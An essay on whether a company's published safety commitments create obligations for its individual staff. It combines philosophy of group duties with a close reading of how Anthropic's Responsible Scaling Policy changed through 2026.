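# Whether an organisation's safety commitments bind its staff: group reasons and individual reasons

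## Group reasons, members' reasons and the question for staff

A safety commitment is a company's statement that it will, or will not, act in a certain way for the sake of safety. In 2023, seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, gave the White House voluntary commitments to make sure their AI products were safe before release. Some of these commitments called for outside oversight of commercial systems, but the journalists O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that these commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

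A company can keep a promise of this kind only through its staff, and what the promise requires of each of them is far from obvious. Philosophers have worked since the 1980s on the general problem of what a group's members ought to do when the group ought to do something. They have written much less about this than about collective blame, as Dietz (2016) pointed out in *What We Together Ought to Do*, though the literature has grown since.

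### A company and four of its staff

In an invented case, a company publishes this sentence: "We will not release a model that scores above 20% on test T until an outside body has checked safeguard S." T could be any test of a dangerous ability, and S any protection against its misuse. Four people work at the company. An evaluator runs T. A release manager makes finished models available to customers. An engineer looks after the payments system and has never worked on a model. The chief executive may well have announced the promise, but if he did, he spoke in the company's name.

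None of the four can keep this promise alone. People have to run T honestly, pass the score on, and bring in the outside body and give it access, and everyone with the power to release the model has to hold off in the meantime. Even the chief executive depends on other people following his orders. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, the first chapter of a book on the duties of groups, makes the same point about states. Britain may have a duty to offer safe harbour to people fleeing conflict, but no member of Britain, including the Prime Minister, can ensure that it does so. However, one person with the right password might be able to break the company's promise alone.

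### Reasons, oughts and duties

Philosophers here use "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Even a very weak consideration qualifies, so in Collins's example she has some reason to eat your car, because it contains iron and iron is good for her. A person ought, *all things considered*, to do whatever she has most reason to do after weighing all her reasons.

A duty carries more weight than a mere reason. *The Tripartite Model* defines a duty as a moral requirement that its bearer should presume to be decisive, so she should let it settle what she does unless something special overrides it. If another duty does override it, the first duty still matters, and regret or remorse is appropriate. A reason or duty is *pro tanto* if it has real weight but other considerations can outweigh it. A release manager could have a pro tanto duty to hold a model back and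 still be right to release it in some emergency.

What a person has a duty to do can also differ from what she ought to do, all things considered. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, allows that someone may have most reason to break a moral obligation. Conversely, he notes that a rescuer may have strong reasons against giving up her own life and still be morally permitted to give it up. So an employee who concludes that she has a duty to delay a release has not yet settled whether she should delay it, all things considered.

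### Two readings of "we ought to"

Suppose someone at the company says, "We ought to hold this model back." The speaker could mean that each employee ought to hold it back, but the payments engineer can't do that because she has no model to hold back. Or the speaker could mean that the company as a unit ought to hold it back. Dietz uses "collective reason" for a reason of the second sort, "a kind of reason whose bearer is the group itself". This report also calls it a *group reason*.

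Dietz argues that the second reading is more than a loose way of talking about individuals, using a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In one version, two industrialists each hold stocks of a chemical. If both release their stocks into the air, global warming reverses. If neither does, warming continues and kills millions. If only one does, the result is far worse than warming. Suppose each will keep her stock whatever the other does. Millions die, yet each did the best she could given what the other was going to do, because releasing her stock alone would have made things far worse.

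Something has plainly gone wrong here, and it is hard to say what if we may speak only of individuals:

- We could say that each of them ought to release her stock. But then each ought to do so even when the other will not, and that instruction leads to catastrophe.
- We could say that each ought to release if the other does, and keep if the other keeps. Both of them have complied with that, so it gives us nothing to object to.
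- We could say that they have bad characters. Perhaps they do, but the complaint was about what they did.
- We could say that it would have been nicer if both had released. That treats the outcome like bad weather, although the two of them had it in their power together.

Dietz concludes that the two together ought to release the chemical, and that this is a fact about the pair.

The argument is good, but it relies on the intuition that the pair has done something wrong, not just that the outcome is a pity. Julia Nefsky, whom Dietz quotes, doubts that this intuition means much. If the claim that a group did wrong does not imply that any individual had reason to act otherwise, she asks, in what sense does it tell anyone what to do? Dietz answers that he sees no reason why what groups ought to do should matter only by affecting what individuals ought to do. That may satisfy a theorist, but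 it won't satisfy an employee, who can decide only what she herself will do and needs to know how to get from the company's reason to her own.

Another gap is that Dietz sets aside the issues peculiar to corporations, while Collins writes about duties and takes no position on whether her arguments carry over to groups' reasons. Dietz's groups are any people who could agree on a plan and carry it out. A company is more than that, because it has its own procedure for reaching decisions and acting on them. A group with such a procedure is roughly what philosophers mean by a *group agent*.

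### The employee's part and the employee's influence

Once the company has a group reason, two different reasons might follow for someone who works there.

One is a reason to do her part in what the company ought to do. Dietz calls this a *group-based reason*, because it derives from the group's reason. He borrows the phrase from Christopher Woodard, who derives such reasons from the good or bad consequences of what the group could do. Philosophers disagree about when a group reason gives members such reasons. Dietz thinks it does so only when the others will do their parts too.

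Even where it does, the group's duty may not settle what each member has to do. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, imagines a student Climate Society with a duty to organise a protest for fossil fuel divestment. Aisha could get the permits, Betty could run the social media campaign and Carlos could paint the banner. But the Society's duty does not fix that division, and the protest would go ahead just the same if Carlos got the permits and Aisha painted the banner. Schulz compares this with telling the guests at a birthday party that together they have a claim to the whole cake, which is true but doesn't settle how big a slice each guest can claim. Similarly, the company's published promise requires an outside body to check S, but does not settle who is to find that body, pay it or decide when it has finished.

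The other reason, a *reason to get the group to act*, is a reason for the employee to use what influence she has so that the company does what it should. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins makes the best case for treating it separately. Suppose that her university has a moral duty to divest from fossil fuels. Nothing in her contract or official role concerns the university's investments, so if we look only at her assigned part, the university's duty requires nothing of her. Collins thinks this is the wrong answer. Because she is a member, she plausibly has a pro tanto duty to use her position to push the university towards divestment, whether or not it tells her to, and even if it refuses to admit that it has the duty.

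Collins speaks of a duty rather than only a reason, but the distinction does not depend on accepting that stronger claim. An employee with no part to play can still have some influence over the university. Her neighbour, who does not work there, might also be well placed to push the university to act, and Collins allows that the neighbour could have a duty to do so, though not *as a member*. Perhaps, then, the payments engineer has some reason to speak up about the model, but no more than any well-placed outsider would have.

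For the four employees the two kinds of reason would look something like this, if they exist at all:

| Employee | Her or his part in keeping the promise | Influence over whether the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Run T properly and report the true score | Object if someone explains the score away |
| Release manager | Hold the model until the check is complete | Ask for proof of the check, and raise the alarm if there is none |
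| Payments engineer | None | Ask questions, sign a letter, talk to colleagues |
| Chief executive | Commission the check and order the delay | Budgets, deadlines, appointments and most of what the others need |

### Duty and blame

People often ask who is "responsible" for a company's broken promise. This can mean who caused the outcome, who deserves blame for it, or who had a duty to prevent it. Schulz largely avoids the word because of this ambiguity. A person considers her duties when she decides what to do, whereas blame comes afterwards, usually from other people.

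Someone can violate a duty without deserving blame. In an example from *The Tripartite Model*, a woman pours what she reasonably believes to be gin into her friend's glass, but it is poison. She has violated her duty not to poison her friend, and a bystander who knew the facts could have knocked the bottle out of her hands. It would be unfair to blame her, but she should still apologise. Dietz notes that someone may also escape blame for doing what they had strong reasons not to do, because the temptation was so hard to resist.

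The same thing happens inside organisations. Suppose Starbucks has a duty to ensure that its coffee growers earn a decent wage. Sam, an executive, reasonably believes that her colleagues won't do their bit, so she doesn't do hers. But they would have joined in if she had started. Collins thinks Sam has failed in her duty but has an excuse. Holly Lawford-Smith, another philosopher of group obligation, builds the exception into the duty, so that each person must either do their bit or reasonably believe that it would be pointless. On that version, Sam has done her duty. Collins replies that if I leave a drowning toddler in the water because I reasonably but falsely believe that I would drown too, we don't usually think I have fully done my duty, only that nobody should blame me.

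Readers who already think that duties depend on the facts will judge I-was-misinformed cases differently from those who think duties depend on what a person could have known, and the toddler example won't change many minds. The disagreement still matters for staff. A release manager might let the model be released because he is reasonably but wrongly sure that the chief executive would overrule him. If Lawford-Smith is right, the manager can consider the matter closed. If Collins is right, he did less than his duty required, and he may now have new duties, such as helping to fix the procedures that left him with a false belief.

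### Three senses of "bind"

Whether a safety commitment binds staff depends on what "bind" means. It could mean that the commitment gives them a moral duty, that their contracts require them to act on it and the company could discipline them if they didn't, or that a statute requires something of them and the state can enforce it. Collins's university case shows how the first two differ, since a member may have a moral duty to push for divestment even though her contract includes no such duty.

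Law is a separate matter. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, contrasts American policy, which has relied heavily on voluntary commitments, with the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 statute with binding rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal requirements can also be removed quickly. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A rule addressed to a company may also not apply to its individual employees.

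Calling a company's commitment "voluntary" means only that no law forced the company to make it. People make most of their promises voluntarily, and we still think they should keep them. *The Tripartite Model* assumes that organised groups, too, can have duties to keep their promises. If so, a company can have a moral duty to keep a commitment that no court would enforce, and its employees still have to work out what that duty means for them.

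### The order of the questions

An employee who wants to know what the promise about test T requires of her has to answer several questions in order. She can hardly work out her share of an obligation before she knows whether the company has one.

1. Can the company have an obligation of its own, beyond the obligations of the people in it?
2. What exactly has it committed itself to?
3. If the company has a reason to hold the model back, does each employee have a reason to do her part?
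4. Which roles and procedures turn the commitment into tasks for particular people?
5. What does each role-holder owe, and does someone whose job is unrelated to the commitment owe anything?
6. Do other ties bind her as well, such as a joint commitment with her colleagues, her contract or a professional code?
7. Which of her other reasons and duties can outweigh what she owes?
8. What should she do if the company breaks its commitment, or withdraws it?

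## Checking whether the organisation can have an obligation of its own

Dietz's two main cases support the idea that groups have reasons of their own. But the people in those cases have no organisation at all, so it takes a separate argument to show whether a company is the right kind of group to have a duty.

### Gibbard's case

In its basic form, Gibbard's case has two people, each with two options.

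| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| **I do A** | Second-best | Bad |
| **I do B** | Bad | Best |

For the two industrialists, A means keeping the chemical and B means releasing it. If both are stubborn, they end up in the top left cell, where neither can do better by switching alone.

Blaming the industrialists' characters, or regretting the outcome, did not explain what was wrong with what they did. Dietz considers two further explanations that refer only to individuals. Derek Parfit, whose work on such cases Dietz builds on, suggested that we might both have done B if either of us had proposed it, so each of us acted wrongly earlier by keeping quiet. Dietz replies that this fails if each of us would have done A whatever the other said, because then nobody's silence made things worse. On Donald Regan's theory, very roughly, each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating,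 and do so from the right motives. Two stubborn people fail this test because of their motives. But Regan would agree that A was the right act for each of them, so he hasn't found anything wrong with what they did either.

Parfit's explanation probably covers a lot of what goes wrong at work. Colleagues can usually talk to each other, so someone who stays silent in a meeting that approves a dangerous release has often done something wrong as an individual. Gibbard's case supports group reasons only where speaking up would have been useless.

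### The firing squad

Dietz adapts another case from Parfit to cover harm. You and I both shoot the same innocent person, who dies. Both bullets contribute to the death, but either alone would have been fatal, and each of us would have fired whatever the other did. So each of us can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. The same could happen in a company where one signature is enough to release a model and two managers sign.

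An individualist could answer that at least one of us caused the death, and that killing is wrong even when it doesn't hasten death. Dietz thinks this answer understates the wrong. He imagines two hospital patients dying of a disease. A drug would cure the disease and make their organs safe to transplant, but it would also kill them painlessly at the exact moment the disease would have. The patients are happy to donate their organs but refuse the drug. If their doctor gives it to them anyway, she can save someone else's life. Dietz thinks it is at least debatable whether she should, although we normally reject killing people to save others. So a killing that doesn't hasten death must be less serious than a normal one, and even two such killings don't account for how wrong the shooting is. The patients' refusal weakens the example, because anyone who thinks it settles the matter will find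 the doctor's act plainly wrong.

Parfit himself thought that an act which harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Dietz asks why belonging to the set should make my act wrong if there is nothing wrong with the set. The set must be more than a bad thing to happen. Suppose a man's body produces a chemical that causes him pain, and his favourite food contains the same chemical. His body already produces more than enough to cause the pain, so the food makes no difference. The food and his body would produce the pain together, but it isn't wrong for you to offer him the food. Dietz concludes that harm we do together with other people is open to a special criticism, that *we* acted wrongly. In the shooting case, the two of us had a strong reason not to shoot, because together we would kill someone and hasten his death.

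Dietz also argues, from the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a group has a reason to do what would be better for all its members. He has no similar case for promises, and says only that if individuals always have a reason to keep their promises, groups might too. He also doubts that groups have all the reasons that individuals have. His cases therefore support a company's reason not to release something dangerous more directly than its reason to keep its word. Collins, by contrast, assumes that organised groups can have every kind of duty to act that individuals have, including duties to keep their promises. *The Tripartite Model* refers to her earlier work with Holly Lawford-Smith for the argument.

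### Nefsky's doubt

Julia Nefsky doubts whether such a claim about a group tells anyone what to do. Her doubt has most force in Gibbard's case, because neither person ought to have acted differently given what the other was going to do.

Dietz insists that what groups ought to do matters in itself, but also gives a more practical answer. Suppose two people accept only that each *person* should always do whatever makes things go best. They can both do A and comply perfectly, since neither could improve things by switching alone. If they also accept that each *group* should do whatever makes things go best, they comply only if they both do B. So accepting the claim about groups could make a big difference to what happens, even if it never changes what either person ought to do given the other's choice.

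That works only if somebody asks what the group should do. Two strangers who never ask can't be guided by the correct answer. A company is better placed because its board can meet, ask what the company should do, and turn the answer into instructions. If Nefsky asks who should heed the claim that the company ought to hold its model back, we can at least name the board.

### What makes a company an agent

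Peter French gave an influential account of how a company can act in its own right, notably in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). His account relies on what he called the *corporate internal decision structure*, which consists of an organisation chart, showing the company's posts and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. A rule of procedure might require a majority vote of the board, and a rule of policy might require the decision to fit the company's established aims. French would say that the company released a model if the board voted for the release in the proper way and the release manager carried it out, but not if the manager released it on his own initiative to annoy his boss.

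The requirement about policy is awkward if we take it strictly. If the promise about test T is part of company policy and the board votes to break it, the decision does not fit that policy, so we might have to say that only some directors broke the promise and the company did not. Collins does not require a collective's policies to stay the same, which makes it easier to say that the company itself broke its promise.

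In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent, roughly, as something that has beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be, and acts on the beliefs to satisfy the preferences. A group can be an agent if its members organise themselves so that the group does this too. A group that simply adopts whatever most of its members believe can end up with contradictory beliefs.

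A company might have a release committee of three people, A, B and C, and a rule that it releases a model if and only if the model has passed the test and the safeguards are ready.

| | Did it pass the test? | Are the safeguards ready? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **B** | Yes | No | No |
| **C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

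Each member is consistent. But separate majorities accept that the model passed and that the safeguards are ready, while a majority rejects the release that follows from those two answers. If the committee votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, it releases the model, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it votes only on release, it holds the model back but can't say which condition failed, because for each condition a majority thinks it was met.

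More committee members or a cleverer rule won't necessarily help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of views from each member;
- count all members equally;
- settle every question by the same method, looking only at the votes on that question;
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

So to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and polling the staff on each question is not enough to establish the company's view. This is not mysterious, since the votes and the rule together determine the result. The paradox does not refute the objection that a committee with a rule is still only three people and a rule. But it does show that the company's verdict can differ from that of most of the people who produced it, which is a good reason to distinguish between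 the two.

The choice of procedure also matters for safety, because a committee that votes directly on release will never release a model that voting on each condition separately would have held back. To be consistent, a member who votes for release must accept both conditions, so any majority for release is also a majority for each condition. But both conditions can win majorities even when release does not, as happens here.

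### Collins's three kinds of group

Collins sorts every group into one of three kinds. A *collective* consists of agents who share a group-level procedure for making decisions, operate it more or less rationally, and can use it to attend to moral considerations. *The Tripartite Model* gives three conditions for sharing such a procedure:

1. The members are committed, perhaps only tacitly, to abide by its results. Other considerations can override this commitment.
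2. The procedure draws on what the members do, such as voting or speaking in meetings, but it differs from the way any of them decides for herself.
3. The group can carry out its decisions only through its members' actions, and those actions are also the group's.

Collins illustrates the third condition with a teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it because the state has put it on the curriculum. The teaching is her own act, but we can't explain it without mentioning the state.

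Collins's conditions for being a collective are easy to meet. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch are a collective, even if they end up eating pizza that none of them wanted because each was trying to please the others. Unlike List and Pettit, Collins also allows a collective in which one member dictates the group's view, so a company whose chief executive decides everything can still be a collective.

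| Kind of group | What its members share | Some of Collins's examples | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | A procedure for making decisions | The UK, the friends at the beach | The group itself |
| Coalition | An openly held goal and a readiness to work with each other towards it, but no such procedure | Environmentalists, the oil lobby | Each member separately |
| Combination | Neither of these | Humanity, the people in a pub | Each member separately |

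When a collective has a duty, its members acquire membership duties, which concern how they use their roles. Members of coalitions and combinations can have only what Collins calls *coordination duties*, which require each member to act in response to the others, aiming to produce the important outcome. A member of a coalition may presume that the others will do their parts in the best plan, but a member of a combination cannot presume this and must work out what to do in light of what the others might do.

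Collins argues that a coalition can't have duties because anything with duties must be able to *fulfil* at least one of them, and a coalition can't. By fulfilling a duty, she means doing what it requires for the reasons that make it a duty. This takes the ability to make decisions, which a coalition lacks because it has no decision procedure. She thinks the same requirement explains why babies and dogs have no duties.

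### Do duties require a decision procedure?

Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, argues that Collins needs "decision" to mean two different things. He imagines Fara, who is destitute. A stranger leaves a wallet on the seat next to her, and it never occurs to her to keep it. She deserves credit for that, but she didn't decide anything in the ordinary sense. A second case involves strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. One starts towards him, others follow, and each adjusts to the people nearby until they have formed a human chain and saved him. If we stretch "decision" to cover Fara's case, it seems to cover the strangers' too, even though they had no decision-making procedure.

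Collins replies that if Fara deserves praise, it is because of her earlier decisions about what kind of person to be. If she never made any, we may admire her but shouldn't praise her. Collins also argues that the strangers make no decision as a group, because a decision has to fit among the beliefs and intentions of whoever makes it, and the group has none of its own. She points out that the weather can also produce an outcome without deciding anything.

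Collins's answer about the strangers is better than her answer about Fara, whose honesty seems to deserve praise even if she never thought about becoming honest. Still, Björnsson's alternative doesn't require the strangers to decide anything. On his account, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and would come about, in a normal way, if the members cared as much as morality can demand of them. Suppose a small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved to one side together. The passengers have an obligation not to capsize it, and they meet it by sitting quietly after a hard day's work. Björnsson objects that when there is no sign of danger, none of them has a coordination duty to take steps to avoid capsizing the ferry. Collins answers that she should have worded those duties differently, since some of them require no thought at all.

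Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that the three categories are worth having. On a ride with two friends, she attended to one of them, Jane, after a bad fall, while the other, Alice, held the horses. As Schwenkenbecher reads Collins, if she tells Alice to take the horses, she and Alice are a collective with a duty to help Jane. If they divide the same tasks by exchanging glances, they are only a coalition, and the group has no duty. A few spoken words are too small a difference to decide whether a group has a duty. Schwenkenbecher would rather ask what each person could know about the problem and about what the others would do.

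Collins answers that people need to do more than talk to form a collective, since they have to meet all three conditions. The riders may well have met them before the fall, when they were choosing routes and speeds together. She also thinks we need to know who the agents are before we can ask what they could know. This deals with the riders' case, but it doesn't remove the worry that a small change in how people make decisions could create or abolish a duty.

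The third objection concerns reasoning. In a case from Blomberg and Petersson's *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is trapped in the first room and two in the second. The rescuers can save whoever is in a room only if both go there, and they can't communicate. Obviously, both should go to the second room. But if each asks only "What should I do?", the answer is to go wherever the other goes, and neither can work out where that is.

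Agnetha can't consistently choose a room by treating Benny's two choices as equally likely. On that assumption, the expected number of children saved is 0.5 × 2 = 1 if she goes to the second room and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she goes to the first. But Benny can do the same calculation, and Agnetha knows it, so she should conclude that he will probably go to the second room. This contradicts her assumption that the chance was exactly 50%. Blomberg and Petersson think that Collins's account of reasoning in coalitions either has this flaw or describes a psychological process that may not be rational.

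Blomberg and Petersson propose that each person should ask "What should *we* do?" and then do her or his part. They say people can have an obligation together, without forming a group agent, if the act would bring about the morally best outcome available, they are able to do it together, and each is able in that situation to take the group's point of view and reason from it. Collins replies that this proposal is no better, because people don't choose to take the group's point of view; something in the situation prompts them to. Blomberg and Petersson answer that once Agnetha has taken it, going to the second room is at least rational from her standpoint. Their argument is the stronger one, though they are somewhat sceptical about extending such small, simple cases to large groups.

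### Where a company and the AI industry fall

These critics disagree with Collins about unorganised groups, but none of them denies that a company can have duties. A company easily meets her conditions because its staff generally accept its decisions, it reaches those decisions through meetings and reports, and it can act only through its staff. Björnsson notes, however, that even if collectives are the only groups that have duties, some collectives might not have them, because on some moral theories a duty-bearer needs lasting interests or a certain kind of self-government. That might exclude three friends choosing lunch, but a company at least has lasting interests.

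Taken together, AI developers are for most purposes a combination rather than a coalition. Collins holds that members of a coalition must share the very same goal. Two tennis players who each want to win do not share a goal, because each wants a different person to win, and neither do bankers who each want only their own bank to survive. The same is true of AI developers who each want to be ahead of the others. They might form a coalition around a narrower goal, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, if they held it openly and were ready to work with each other on it. The seven companies that made similar promises to the White House did not become a collective by doing so, because the promises gave them no common procedure for making decisions. A joint body could provide one if they all committed to following its decisions. Collins allows that even companies fixing prices together might be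 a collective.

Collins would take the claim that "AI developers have a duty to slow down" to mean that each developer has a duty to take steps in response to the others. Björnsson could accept that the developers have the duty together, provided that they would slow down if they all cared as they should. Dietz does not require the group to be organised either, although he writes about sets of people and about reasons rather than duties. An employee does not need to settle this disagreement before working out what her own company's promise requires.

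### Acting for one reason rather than another

Even if the company can have a duty, it may be hard to say why it acted, a problem the philosopher Jessica Brown raised in 2022. Praise and blame depend partly on a person's reason for acting, so if groups are responsible in the way that people are, a group must be able to act for one reason rather than another. Brown finds problems both in accounts that build the group's reason out of its members' reasons and in accounts that give the group a reason separate from theirs.

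The first kind of account has a problem if the company's three directors all vote to hold the model back, but one is worried about safety, one about the company's reputation, and one about a lawsuit. No reason then has a majority. The account also has a problem if all three were privately thinking of reputation but discussed and minuted only the missing check on safeguard S. A count of their motives would then give reputation as the company's reason, while the company's own procedure would give safety.

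This matters for Collins's argument as well as for praise and blame. She requires anything with duties to be able to fulfil at least one of them for the right reasons. If no company could hold a model back *because* it was dangerous, companies would fail her test along with the strangers on the beach. Brown ends by suggesting several possible solutions. We could look at the company's procedure and ask whether the directors would still have held the model back if the danger had been the same but nobody outside could have found out. If they would have released it, it is hard to believe that safety was the company's reason, even if it is the reason recorded in the minutes.

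## Reading what an AI company has committed itself to

The invented company's promise about test T fits into one sentence. Real AI developers put theirs in long documents, usually called *safety frameworks*, which state what risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the AI-testing nonprofit METR before the revisions of 2026, lists twelve developers with a framework. Anthropic's framework is 21 pages long, and a single row of its main table can contain a promise, a forecast and some advice to other companies. An employee has to tell these apart before she can know what her company must do.

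She also has to check whether the writer is speaking for the company. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can speak for it, but he doesn't do so in every sentence he publishes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes "I suggest" when he proposes new laws and "we have taken" when he reports what Anthropic has done.

### Promises, intentions and policies

Suppose I promise to meet your train at six. On T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), roughly, if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand that I am doing this, then I must follow through unless you let me off or I have some special justification. I can't release myself just by ringing you at five to say I've changed my mind.

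If I say only that I'm *planning* to meet your train, I may change my plans. But Scanlon thinks I still owe it to you to take care not to raise false expectations that could cause you a serious loss, and to take reasonable steps to prevent that loss if I have raised one. Ringing you at five might well be enough, if you can still find a taxi.

A policy is a standing decision about how to handle a certain kind of case, and whoever adopts it can usually revise it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. But a policy can carry a promise. A shop that accepts returns for 30 days can end that policy tomorrow, but it should still take back the coat it sold you yesterday.

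| What the company says | What it owes if it changes its mind |
|---|---|
| **Promise:** "We will not release the model until someone outside has checked the safeguard" | To hold the model back anyway, unless the people it promised let it off or something more important overrides the promise |
| **Declared intention:** "We plan to have the safeguard checked" | A warning in good time to people who may be relying on the plan |
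| **Revisable policy:** "Under our current policy, which we may update, someone outside checks the safeguard" | To follow the policy until it has properly revised it, and to be fair to people who have already relied on it |

The verb is some evidence of which kind of statement we are reading, since "will" usually commits a company to more than "intend" or "aim", but it can mislead. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* begins "We will establish" and sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for a method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic added that it had "moderate confidence" of success, and its main policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments". It met this one in October 2026, nearly three months early. If it had missed the date, it would have owed the public an admission of failure, but it would not have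 broken a promise to have the method ready.

### Who could release the company?

If I promise to meet your train, you can release me. It is much harder to say who could release a company from a promise it has published to the world. The board can't, because it acts for the company that made the promise.

Nobody in particular accepts a published document, so perhaps it isn't a promise to people who never heard of it. That argument is less convincing for people who arranged their lives around the document, some of whom work at the company. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Where the practice was a published commitment, Anthropic knew that these people wanted the assurance and was glad to give it, which comes close to meeting Scanlon's conditions.

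So the company may owe an employee something under a safety commitment, besides needing her help to keep it. But she can give up only her own claim. Her not minding a change of policy doesn't remove the claim of a colleague who turned down a better-paid job because of the old policy.

A company may be able to get out of a foolish promise in two ways, even if it made the promise to many people. It might have a special justification for breaking the promise, or it might have said from the start that it could revise it, so that people were entitled to expect somewhat less. But a power to revise can make the promise worthless. Contract lawyers call "I will do it unless I change my mind" an *illusory promise*. A company promises a little more than this if it must follow a procedure and announce the change.

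### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The pledge dates from the first version, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

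Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all the developers do together. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

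This is a sensible reason for revising a policy, but a weaker one for breaking a promise. The point of a promise is that the other person can count on it even if the promisor later finds a better option. Anyone could also have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause. Still, if keeping the promise would have endangered the people Anthropic meant to protect, that might be a special justification in Scanlon's sense.

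Anthropic stopped promising to pause development of a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one, which is different from deciding not to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* overstated the change by reporting that Anthropic would not stop development in that case. In April 2026 Anthropic published version 3.1 and made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

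### What remains in the current policy

The current text appears to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026. It contains nearly every kind of statement that a company can make about its own future:

| Anthropic's words | What they concern | What they amount to |
|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | A public account of the dangers of its models | A promise, for as long as the version stands |
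| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | A situation in which Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors | A conditional promise |
| "we would strongly consider pausing" | Other dangerous situations | A statement of attitude |
| "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Its safety roadmap | A declared intention, with a promise to report on progress |
| "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Its recommendations for the industry | No commitment |

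Some of the promises leave the company a choice. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. Before concluding that a changed safeguard breaks a promise, an employee would have to know whether Anthropic reported the change and whether it made a "strong attempt", as it says it should, to ensure that lasting changes did not significantly increase the risk.

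The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

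A company can also change what it owes by redefining a condition. Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which are those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic added, among other changes, that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own improvement, which had proved hard to define.

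METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

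Did Anthropic then have to slow down? Its promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if two things are true:

1. Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model.
2. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

The determination might satisfy the first condition, but Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them. The second condition is harder to satisfy, and Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has been met. Anthropic has also promised to delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the danger is contained. So Anthropic could announce that it had reached its own threshold for one of the most serious dangers it tracks and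 not delay anything, without breaking its commitments.

The determination still has consequences, since at this threshold Anthropic plans, among other things, to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats. According to Zinner, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic broke its earlier commitments. He thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep them. But he thinks that people had relied on them, and that breaking them made it harder for other companies and governments to trust Anthropic. Even if they were never hard commitments, he says, walking them back harms a company.

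The best defence of the change was published more than a year before it happened. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He pointed out that companies often labelled them early or exploratory, and said that they would need frequent revision. According to Zvi, Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, later argued for its new policy.

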